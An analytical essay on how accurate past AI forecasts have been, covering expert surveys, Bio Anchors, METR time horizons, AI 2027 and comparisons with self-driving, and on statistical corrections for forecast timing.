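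Prieto doubts that AI capabilities exceed people's expectations while their practical effects fall short, although that pattern would fit the gap between capability and deployment in the self-driving forecasts. The computing questions were partly about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and paper counts over six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also closed before or soon after the release of ChatGPT. An earlier Metaculus series, with 34 resolved questions, showed no bias in either direction.

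The forecast horizon made no detectable difference to accuracy. This gives no evidence that short-range and long-range forecasts erred differently, but it doesn't directly test whether the error switches from too early to too late as the horizon grows.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 people, made up of experts and "superforecasters", who have excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities they gave to four AI results that had happened by July 2025:

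| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI in all four cases. The forecasts were for up to about three years ahead, a range in which Amara's law predicts that people will overestimate a technology.

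The same people were far too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. The two groups forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 and $3.50 a kilogram respectively, but it cost $7.50. As with solar panels and nuclear power, the direction of the error depended on the technology, even though the forecasters and the horizon were the same.

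Across all 38 resolved questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Combining their forecasts made them much more accurate, but still no better than the rule.

### A milestone expected in 2054

Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about events that are still far off, but at least one of those events has already happened. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences predicted when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof by its AI that solves one of the seven, a problem about the equations of fluid flow.

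The signed timing error is −28 years, and the stretch factor is about 0.06. This is among the largest errors in either direction of any AI forecast whose outcome is known, and the forecasters were the people who should have known most about the subject.

Other forecasters did only slightly better. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a standing panel of AI experts, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the most optimistic quarter of its experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or help substantially, by 2040. The most pessimistic quarter gave 30%. Todd, who was generally more bullish than average, gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted such a breakthrough, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

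The forecast horizon alone can't explain Todd's error. On the horizon reading, long-range forecasts should come out too late, but researchers in the 1960s made 30-year forecasts that came out too early. Todd attributes his error to expecting a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having original ideas.

### Cotra's forecast from computing power

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a report, known as *Bio Anchors*, that forecast AI from trends in computing. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level system, mostly by comparison with the brain, then projected when that much would be available, allowing for more efficient algorithms. The median forecast was in the 2050s.

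Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post-mortem, concludes that most of the reasoning behind Cotra's forecast held up but that its date was about 20 years too late. Cotra expected *effective compute*, which is computation adjusted for better algorithms, to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7.

A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that human-level AI needs a trillion times as much effective compute as the systems of 2020, or 12 factors of ten. The wait is then

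12 ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth)

The wait is about 22 years at Cotra's rate and about 12 at the actual rate. Most of the difference comes from algorithms. Cotra assumed they would become 30% more efficient each year, but they became about three times as efficient each year. Correcting that number alone would cut the wait to 13 years.

The low figure came from one study of how efficiently programs could learn to classify images. By 2019 they needed 1/44 as much computation to match a result from 2012, an improvement of about 70% a year. Cotra then reduced the figure, reasoning that progress would be slower on a general task than on a narrow one with a clear score. Later research found that algorithms instead improve much faster on hard tasks, where more remains to be discovered. Cotra meant the adjustment to be cautious, but it made the forecast worse. Cotra had warned that this was the least researched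 part of the model.

The errors in Cotra's inputs are now documented, but we don't yet know whether the date is wrong. The "20 years too late" figure comes from comparing Cotra's forecast with newer ones, which range from the late 2020s to the 2040s according to the post-mortem. If the newer forecasts turn out to be too early, Cotra's date will look better. Some experts still give dates close to it.

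### Forecasts made since 2025

Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in October 2026 and concluded that almost everybody had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, and AI experts less so. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic.

Todd joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025, and his misses are typical. He expected the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, to be 32% at the end of 2026. It was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, so a level he had expected to take 16 months took four at most. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he expected 23% at the end of 2026, but models had reached 53% a year earlier. Most other forecasters had expected even lower scores on both benchmarks.

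AI revenue and use surprised forecasters, as benchmark results had. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but it had already reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Todd's own revenue forecast, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may prove too high.

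Todd gives two reasons why he underestimated the pace of progress, both reminiscent of the experiments on exponential growth. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he set his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one in case the change didn't last. He also didn't appreciate that, when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

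Todd's forecasts were few and he graded them himself, but the standing panel later made a similar error. In April and May 2026, it forecast the length of software task that the best AI could complete 80% of the time at the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters. METR, which runs this test, published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes while the survey was still open.

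### The METR trend

METR's better-known measure is the 50% *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Its growth is a clean test of short-range forecasting because anyone can extend the trend and check the result. In January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who by then worked at METR, forecast 24 hours for the end of the year. Less than two months later, after a new model reached about 12 hours, Cotra (2026) withdrew the forecast as too low in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

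| Basis for the forecast | Doubling time | Forecast for end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trend from 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 16 hours |
| Trend since 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours |
| Trend in 2025 alone | 3.5 months | 54 hours |
| Cotra's median, January | – | 24 hours |
| Cotra's guess, March | – | Over 100 hours |

Cotra relied on a rule of thumb of two doublings a year and later concluded that using only the latest year would have been better.

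The outcome so far is less one-sided than the title of Cotra's post suggests. METR reported in November 2026 that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, in line with the 2025 trend (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). But the best public models reached at most 27 hours on its new tasks, close to the January forecast and far below the March one. The new tasks are harder, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, and the old tasks might well give a much longer horizon. The 12-hour result that prompted the revision was also very uncertain (the plausible range was 5 to 66 hours). Still, Cotra's case suggests that a forecaster who has just underestimated progress can overcorrect.

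### Dates that were too early

Todd found that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18. That is a stretch factor of 1 to 3, similar to that of the students in the planning fallacy experiments.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, lists several that missed:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, expected it to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
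- Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be writing 90% of code in 2025.
- Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

Only one of the five forecasts with a verdict on the site came true, the forecast that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. But the site collects the "loudest" predictions, so its results can't show how accurate company leaders are on average. The four misses also differ widely in size. Hinton's forecast is already at least five years too early. Whether Altman's forecast missed depends on what counts as joining the workforce, since programmers were already using coding agents in 2025.

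*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) noted that Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had also forecast human-level AI within about five years. Those forecasts are unresolved, and most won't be due until around 2030.

*AI 2027* is a forecast written as a month-by-month story in which AI starts to automate AI research and becomes superhuman in 2027. Its authors considered that year the most likely, though their median dates were somewhat later. By Todd's account, events have moved at 70–90% of the story's pace, which puts them two to five months behind after a year and a half, a stretch factor of 1.1 to 1.4. The forecast was therefore slightly too early, but still one of the most accurate of the period.

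Parts of the scenario were too late. In it, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, add that AI may now be speeding up Anthropic's research more than it does at this point in the scenario. They base this on METR's estimate that progress there is about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. If so, AI's effect on research is five months ahead of the scenario. METR's estimate is rough, with plausible values from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

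The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, has a longer series of one-year forecasts. It has graded 69 of them since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It attributes the misses mostly to timing. For example, it forecast in 2018 that access to Asian chipmakers would become part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year, but this took until 2022. Its forecasts were least accurate on investment and geopolitics and much more accurate on research and products.

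This doesn't necessarily confirm the first half of Amara's law, because an event that comes sooner than expected counts as a hit, as it does in the existence tests of older forecasts.

### How the date of human-level AI has moved

None of the forecasts of human-level AI has come out too late, so we can only see whether they are moving earlier or later. AI Impacts asked researchers nearly identical questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The researchers estimated when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

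| Survey | Median date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| AI researchers, 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| Expert panel, 2026 | 2050 | 24 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 2047 | 21 |

The forecast date barely changed for six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, around the release of ChatGPT. Judging by the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 figures, it seems not to have changed since 2023, despite AI's progress since then.

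The two sets of surveys aren't really comparable. The panel includes economists and policy researchers, and it uses a different definition, which requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost. Adamczewski (2024) also points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that researchers give probabilities for a few years rather than a median date. The headline date depends on how the analyst fits a curve to each answer and combines the curves.

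The panel's 2050 date also assumes that human-level AI will arrive this century, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the probability of arrival reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. The experts gave conditional probabilities of 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065, so the panel's overall date is roughly 2057, only slightly earlier than the date the researchers gave in 2016.

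People who follow AI closely have changed their forecasts more, and not always in the same direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks individual forecasters' dates for artificial general intelligence (human-level AI). The dates moved earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in early 2026. Only Todd moved a date earlier in 2025.

The *AI 2027* group also moved its forecasts earlier in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's dates had moved only slightly earlier by August. By November, all of them thought that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027.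 They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would match top experts at almost every intellectual task by the end of that year.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts how other forecasters shortened their timelines after the same METR estimate. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks they are shortening them too quickly. METR's evidence is about how far AI can automate AI research, but people with longer timelines mostly doubt the next step, from superhuman AI researchers to superhuman ability in everything else. That step may need data from fields where it is slow to collect. The experts' forecast of 2050 and the *AI 2027* group's forecast of 2027 are 23 years apart, so at least one of them will be wrong by many years.

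One such disagreement, over a narrower milestone, is nearly settled. In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to match top human forecasters in 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it in one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by July 2026 AI agents had probably matched skilled forecasters on the institute's own benchmark. A year earlier, de Neufville had doubted that language models were the right tool for forecasting. In a contest that summer, a team of ten professionals still finished ahead of the ten best AI systems, but by a margin so small that it could easily have been luck, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Four of the professionals individually beat every AI system, so the very best people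 may still be ahead, but Silver's date looks many years too late either way.

### Horizon, milestone or era?

The table sorts the main results by horizon and by the kind of milestone.

| Forecasts | Horizon | Milestone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders' near dates, 2025–2026 | About 6 months | Mixed | Up to a year too early |
| Todd and the expert panel, AI test scores, 2025–2026 | Under 2 years | Capability | Too late |
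| Superforecasters, AI company revenue | Under 2 years | Deployment | About 5 months too late |
| 2022 tournament, four AI results | Up to 3 years | Capability | Too late |
| Hinton, radiologists | 5 years | Deployment | At least 5 years too early |
| Simon and Good, 1957–1970 | 10–35 years | Capability | 26 to 48 years too early, or more |
| Computer scientists, 1972, median | 20–50 years | Capability | Too early |
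| AI researchers, 2024, open mathematics problem | 30 years | Capability | 28 years too late |

Recent short-range forecasts of AI capabilities came out too late, whereas Amara's law predicts that they would come out too early. This is stronger evidence against the law than the small errors in years suggest, because a short forecast can be too late by at most its own length but too early by any amount.

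Todd's forecasts, the panel's and Cotra's aren't independent failures, because they all missed the same acceleration in 2024 and 2025, much as every solar forecast in an IEA outlook missed the same growth. The forecasts from 2022 are a separate case because they predate the acceleration in AI.

AI deployment has been slower than some forecasts and faster than others, whereas self-driving cars consistently lagged. Radiologists are still at work despite Hinton's prediction, but AI companies' revenue and the use of AI at work both grew faster than forecast. Software can reach millions of customers without a new factory or a permit for each city, which may explain some of the difference.

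The record fits the sequence reading much better than the horizon reading. Simon and Good, early enthusiasts looking decades ahead, gave dates that were too early. The superforecasters of 2022, looking a few years ahead and long after the field's first disappointment, gave dates that were too late. The sequence reading predicts both of these errors, unlike the horizon reading, which predicts neither.

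That success depends on counting from 1956. Today's systems descend from neural networks, whose training began to grow rapidly around 2010. If the technology dates from then, the forecasters of 2022 were working during its first boom and, under Amara's law, should have been too optimistic. The law doesn't specify a starting date, and a supporter who chose 1956 after seeing the results would be doing what Ridley did with Krugman's fax machine comparison.

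The milestones also changed. Simon and Good forecast machines that could do everything, while forecasters in the tournaments predicted results on particular tests. A forecaster can be too pessimistic about next year's test scores and still be too optimistic about human-level AI, because a test covers only the abilities its designers knew how to measure.

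## What correction should an AI timeline forecaster apply?

Amara's law implies that an AI forecaster should move near dates later and distant dates earlier. How far to move them depends on numbers that nobody has measured for AI, and modest changes in those numbers can reverse the advice for long forecasts. A forecaster whose past predictions haven't been scored for accuracy is probably better off keeping the median date, widening the range around it, and forecasting capability and deployment separately.

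### The saying as a formula

A simple formula relates the forecast wait to the actual wait, both in years:

log(actual wait) = a + b × log(forecast wait)

Without the logarithms, the actual wait is e^a times the forecast wait raised to the power *b*. If *b* is 1, every forecast has the same stretch factor, e^a. If *b* is below 1, the stretch factor falls as the horizon grows. Setting the two waits equal gives the crossing point, the horizon at which forecasts come out on time:

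crossing point = exp(a ÷ (1 − b))

The horizon reading of Amara's law needs *b* below 1 and a crossing point within the range of horizons that forecasters use.

Suppose that two-year forecasts typically take 4 years and 20-year forecasts typically take 14. With natural logarithms,

b = log(14 ÷ 4) ÷ log(20 ÷ 2) = 0.54

a = log 4 − b × log 2 = 1.01

The correction lengthens forecasts shorter than about 9 years and shortens longer ones. A ten-year forecast barely changes, but a 24-year forecast shrinks to 15.5 years, so a forecaster who predicted 2050 would change the date to 2042.

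These inputs are invented, and the results are sensitive to them:

| 2-year forecasts take | 20-year forecasts take | b | Crossing point | 10-year forecast becomes | 24-year forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 14 years | 0.54 | 9 years | 9.6 years | 15.5 years |
| 3 years | 14 years | 0.67 | 7 years | 8.8 years | 15.8 years |
| 4 years | 10 years | 0.40 | 6 years | 7.6 years | 10.8 years |
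| 4 years | 22 years | 0.74 | 29 years | 13.2 years | 25.2 years |
| 4 years | 40 years | 1.00 | None | 20 years | 48 years |
| 1.5 years | 14 years | 0.97 | About an hour | 7.1 years | 16.7 years |

The correction depends mostly on the assumption about 20-year forecasts. If events forecast to be 20 years away take 22 years instead of 14, the crossing point moves from 9 years to 29, and the rule lengthens a 24-year forecast instead of shortening it. In the last row, short forecasts are also too late, as recent forecasts of AI test scores were. The slope is still below 1, but the crossing point is about an hour, so forecasts of any useful length are too late, with no switch from early to late.

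A forecaster can't get the missing correction factor from the history of AI, because past errors vary too much. Herbert Simon's chess forecast took four times as long to come true as he expected, while the solution to the open mathematics problem, which researchers expected in 2054, took about 0.06 times as long as forecast. Multiplying the expert panel's 24-year wait for human-level AI by four gives 2122, and multiplying it by 0.06 gives late 2027.

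### A slope measured in hours

The closest published fits are to programmers' estimates of how long their own tasks will take. *What is known about software effort estimation in 2021* (2021), a post on Derek Jones's blog Shape of Code, reports that actual time is roughly a constant multiplied by the estimate to the power 0.9, which is the same formula with a *b* of 0.9. The programmers underestimated short tasks and overestimated long ones, and they didn't become more accurate with practice. Most of the tasks took no more than a few hours, and the formula often explained only about half of the variation.

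Even this mild version of Amara's pattern may come from random error in the estimates. Shape of Code's *Modelling estimate/actual including uncertainty in the estimate* (2024) finds a slope of 0.87 for one dataset before allowing for that error, and between 1.03 and 1.07 afterward. The size of the error comes from an experiment in which seven people unknowingly estimated the same six tasks twice. A task estimated at 20 hours takes about 14 on the first fit and 20 to 22 after the adjustment, and the tendency to overestimate long tasks disappears.

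The adjusted slope is the right one for testing whether programmers are biased. The original 0.87 is better for correcting a single estimate, because that estimate still contains random error and regression to the mean still applies. A forecaster could therefore have good reason to shorten long forecasts without assuming anything about human psychology. But the 0.87 slope works only for estimates about as noisy as those used to fit it, and for tasks with a similar spread of lengths.

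A slope fitted to old estimates can become useless when working methods change. In 2026 Shape of Code obtained 4,271 task records from Kultrix, a small software studio in Ukraine, and found the studio's estimates much more accurate than those in the older data. Oleksandr Padura, who runs the studio, thinks this is because developers use a coding agent to build a cheap clickable prototype before they estimate, and the client checks it. If a prototype can improve estimates that much, a slope fitted to technology forecasts from the 1960s may not suit today's AI forecasts.

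### Five policies

The next table applies five policies to a short and a long forecast. The stretch of 1.33 corresponds to progress at 75% of the expected pace. The ranges are meant to contain the true wait 80% of the time, assuming the errors have a standard deviation of a factor of two. The doubling for deployment is only an illustration.

| Policy | 4-year forecast | 24-year forecast |
|---|---|---|
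| No correction | 4 years | 24 years |
| Amara rule, as in the worked case | 5.8 years | 15.5 years |
| Uniform stretch of 1.33 | 5.3 years | 32 years |
| Wider range, same median | 4 years (1.6 to 9.7) | 24 years (10 to 58) |
| Separate corrections | Capability 4, deployment 8 | Capability 24, deployment 48 |

The Amara rule and the uniform stretch give nearly the same result for the short forecast. Their results for the long forecast differ by a factor of two, but both are well inside the wider range.

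The best-documented correction to AI forecasts lengthens all the remaining times by the same factor. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) described a four-step method: write a detailed scenario, wait, measure how fast events are moving compared with it, and adjust the remaining dates. They found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. *AI 2027* was published in April 2025 and had AI advance from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those times by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. When they also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, the range became mid-2028 to mid-2030.

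The 65% figure depended on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first, which gave 58–66%. The mean of the individual predictions was 75%, and the median was 84%. The stretch factor could therefore have been between 1.2 and 1.7.

The same factor was also applied to forecasts that had erred in opposite directions. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the forecast of $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the forecast of 85%. Stretching every date by the same amount would have made the revenue forecast worse.

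The correction had shrunk by August, when Lifland and colleagues put the pace of progress at 70–90% of the scenario's. At 75%, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. A forecaster who had settled on a correction in February would have been using an outdated one within six months.

A forecaster who can't decide between a uniform stretch and the Amara rule can use a correction between the two. *Discrete proportional-hazards modelling of lithium-ion battery end of life under interval inspection* (2026) recalibrates predictions of battery failure with an intercept and a slope, and adds a penalty that grows as the slope moves away from 1. A heavy penalty leaves only a general shift, while a light one lets the data set the slope. The paper finds no penalty that is always best, because a free slope fits the data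 more closely but is less reliable when the sample is small.

In the worked case, a slope halfway between 0.54 and 1 turns a 24-year forecast into 21 years, if the line still passes through the middle of the data. The full Amara rule gives 15.5 years, and a uniform stretch fitted to the same data gives 28. AI forecasters have so little evidence that the penalty should be heavy, which means giving up most of the Amara correction.

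The cases best support separate corrections for different kinds of milestone. With self-driving cars, the direction of the error depended mostly on the milestone. AI revenue arrived sooner than forecasters expected, so doubling every forecast time to deployment would be a poor rule for software. It may be better to base the correction on whether deployment needs new factories, vehicles or permits. But each extra category leaves fewer past cases for estimating its correction, and nobody has tested such a scheme on AI forecasts it wasn't designed to explain.

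### Testing a correction before using it

A fair comparison of these policies requires fitting each one to earlier forecasts and scoring it on later ones. Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, did this for 18 quantities in the EIA's U.S. forecasts, including gas prices and electricity sales. They measured the errors up to 2002, then tested corrections on forecasts published between 2003 and 2014.

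Past errors were a rough guide to the size of later errors, but seldom to their direction. Shifting the forecasts by the median past error usually made them worse, and helped with only two quantities, coal production and household energy use. Widening the uncertainty range around the forecasts worked much better. For all 18 quantities, a bell curve centred on the unshifted forecast, and as wide as the past errors, described the uncertainty better than the agency's own high and low scenarios.

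This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of shifting a forecast and widening it, but it concerns quantities rather than dates. Some errors do persist. For example, a forecaster who raised the EIA's solar forecasts because earlier ones were too low would have been right for many years. Shifting a forecast therefore requires evidence that the bias has lasted in that field, and preferably an explanation of why it should continue.

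An analyst who splits AI forecasts into one set to fit a correction and another to test it also has to keep forecasts of the same event in the same set. If Elon Musk's predicted dates for self-driving cars were divided between the two sets, the correction would look excellent, because the same delay determines the error in both. The test would not show whether the correction works for AI forecasts of other events.

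Including unresolved forecasts can change the correction from shortening a timeline to lengthening it, as it does for the RAND forecasts of 1964. Among the forecasts that came true, the 20-year forecasts took 13 years on average and the 36-year forecasts took 26. A line through these two points turns a 24-year forecast into 16 years. Including the unresolved forecasts at their minimum waits raises the averages to at least 33 and 47 years, and the same method then turns a 24-year forecast into at least 37 years.

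Even the second line's slope is unreliable, because every event that had not happened by 2017 gets the same minimum wait of 53 years, whether the panel expected it in 1984 or 2000. This flattens the line and gives a *b* of 0.62, which looks like half of Amara's law, although the crossing point is over 70 years. Survival analysis is a better method because it uses the probability of the actual wait for events that have happened and, for the rest, the probability that the wait is longer than the time elapsed so far.

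Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, shows that a few events resolved before their deadlines can distort a forecasting record. He simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the true probability that each would happen by its deadline. When he checked before all the deadlines had passed, the events seemed to happen more often than forecast. In real data from the forecasting site Metaculus, only 35 of 2,018 events had resolved while their deadlines were still in the future, but including them raised the apparent frequency of events by about 1.5 percentage points.

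Lehmann's remedy is to drop forecasts whose deadlines haven't passed, even if the event has already happened. For AI, the early solution of a Millennium Prize problem can't by itself justify shortening all forecasts for the 2050s, because the other events forecast for that decade can't be late yet. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) warns that the same bias arises when an analyst groups forecasts by how long the events actually took.

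Waiting until 2050 to score a forecast is hardly practical. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, work out what an auditor can fairly score earlier. They work at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, where a flood forecast may cover only seven days and the river may not flood in that time. They prove that forecasts of the median wait can still be ranked fairly if observation stops at a fixed time, but forecasts of the average wait can't.

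An auditor can score a forecast of the median wait by capping both the forecast and the outcome at the cut-off, then taking the difference. Suppose the cut-off is ten years and the event hasn't happened by then. A five-year forecast has an error of 5 and a 24-year forecast has an error of 0. If the event happens in year 4, the errors are 1 and 6. This doesn't work for a forecast of the average wait, because the average depends on how long after the cut-off the remaining events happen. The method lets an auditor compare AI forecasters after ten years, but it always gives forecasts of 24 and 40 years the same error, so it can't reveal the long end of Amara's curve.

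### Is self-driving a fair comparison?

Some people would take the correction from self-driving cars, where the typical stretch factor is at least 2, but recent AI progress has not lagged forecasts in the same way. Lee wrote in January 2025 that the mood in the AI industry felt a lot like the mood in self-driving in 2018, the year of Waymo's minivan announcement. That resemblance is a reason for caution. But almost two years after Waymo's announcement, nobody had opened a driverless taxi service to the public, whereas in the two years after Lee's essay, AI systems passed most of the test scores forecasters had expected of them, often well ahead of time.

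Brooks made a stricter version of the argument in 2019. He argued that a machine that matches people at everything must be able to drive, so human-level AI is at least as hard as self-driving, and a delay to self-driving implies a delay to human-level AI. The bound is sound if "everything" includes driving. But it changes a forecast only if the forecaster expected human-level AI soon after self-driving cars. Someone who expected the cars in 2020 and human-level AI in 2050 can keep the 2050 date even if the cars arrive ten years late. Many current definitions of human-level AI also cover only mainly non-physical work, which excludes driving.

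A better argument for the comparison is that the difficulty of both problems becomes clear gradually. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* points out that engineers couldn't learn about fire hoses and wet concrete until their cars could stay in a lane long enough to encounter them. Progress therefore raises estimates of the remaining work. The essay suggests that this explains the first half of Amara's law, and concludes that estimates based on current abilities will tend to be optimistic. It also warns that AI may master particular tasks unexpectedly quickly, because they turn out not to need general intelligence.

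The second warning has held up better than some of the essay's other expectations. For example, the essay expressed doubt that larger language models would soon manage long, iterative work, but AI agents now complete software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. Undiscovered obstacles may still lie between such tasks and everything a person can do.

Forecasters sometimes use Hofstadter's law as a *prior*, a starting assumption that they adjust as evidence comes in. They start by assuming that AI will take longer than it seems, whatever the details. The law doesn't specify how much longer, and taken literally it requires lengthening every corrected forecast again. It would also have lengthened forecasts for smartphones and solar panels. If the prior matters only when forecasters have neglected it, as a defender could argue, someone has to check whether they have.

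People who reject the comparison with self-driving mostly argue that a driving mistake can kill someone, whereas a programmer can test code and throw away what doesn't work. In the October 2025 interview, Patel raised this argument with Andrej Karpathy, noting that a human driver makes a mistake about every seven years and that few people would demand the same reliability of a coding agent. Karpathy replied that serious software has the same problem, because one security hole can expose the records of hundreds of millions of people. An AI that writes code constantly would also produce seven years' worth of human output in much less time. The reply is convincing for banking systems, but much less so for a draft that somebody will read before using it.

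AI companies also don't have to build a fleet as robotaxi companies do, because each extra copy of a model needs only computing power. Karpathy agreed, saying "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world". But he still expected AI to meet its own versions of the legal, insurance and public-acceptance problems that robotaxis face. He was also unsure about Patel's suggestion that language models already have the common sense that self-driving engineers spent years trying to build.

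A related difference is that models in cars have far less room to grow than models in data centres, because a car's computer has to run on little power. A commenter on *Self-driving car bets* (2023) estimates that making Tesla's computer ten times as large would reduce the car's range by about 6%.

The last reply is that AI may speed up its own research, which a self-driving car can't do. Suppose the pace of research doubles every five years. Work that would take 24 years at today's pace then takes 10.6, and work that would take two years takes 1.8. The feedback shortens long waits much more than short ones, which produces a slope below 1 without any early overestimate. A forecaster who had ignored the feedback should move distant dates earlier. But the *AI 2027* group's model already includes it, and the feedback may be weaker than expected if experiments or data limit the pace of research.

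*Self-driving car bets*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is a useful guide to how much to learn from self-driving. In early 2016 Christiano put a 60% chance on driverless ride services being available in ten American cities by July 2023, and he bet on it at even odds. He then made about a dozen similar bets, because almost everyone disagreed with him. After losing, he thought that 30–40% would have been reasonable and that 10% would have been about as bad an estimate as 60%. He also disputed that the experts had been wildly optimistic, since the three people he had asked who worked on self-driving had thought even odds were crazy.

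He concluded that he should trust sceptical assumptions only somewhat more. When asked in 2023 for a new date, he gave a median of about two and a half years, or roughly January 2026, for self-driving services to reach ten of the 50 largest cities. Waymo reached ten cities in February 2026, although his test was a little stricter about which ones counted. If he had doubled his estimate because of the lost bets, it would have been more than two years too late. He gave about a 30% chance that AI would have an economic impact like that of cheap simulated experts by July 2033. He noted that the AI researchers he most respected thought this was too low, whereas in self-driving the people closest to the work had been more sceptical than he was.

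### Correcting twice

A published date may already contain a correction. Suppose a model predicts a wait of four years, and its author multiplies by 1.5 because past projects ran late. A reader who sees "six years" and applies the same factor gets nine. Each correction is reasonable alone, but together they multiply the original forecast by 2.25.

The *AI 2027* group's updates show how easily this could happen. For an earlier milestone, Eli Lifland's model gave December 2028, but he published a median of 2030 to allow for mistakes in the model. According to Lifland and colleagues, he still adds time for such mistakes, but less than before because the new model is better tested. Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident about when AI could replace programmers, and lowered the 70% chance it gave for January 2030 to 60%.

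Other corrections are hidden in the inputs. The group also uses a simple calculation based on *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up coding. It assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate until it reaches the level at which a company could do without human programmers, which Daniel Kokotajlo puts at 20. A survey of Anthropic's staff suggested an uplift of 4 and a doubling time of about three and a half months, which would take about nine months to get there. Kokotajlo thought the staff probably overestimated, weighed their answers against lower estimates, and used an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months:

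log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) × 5 months = 21 months

The 21 months already include an adjustment for exaggeration by AI companies, which more than doubled the wait. A reader who lengthened the wait again for the same reason would be making that adjustment twice.

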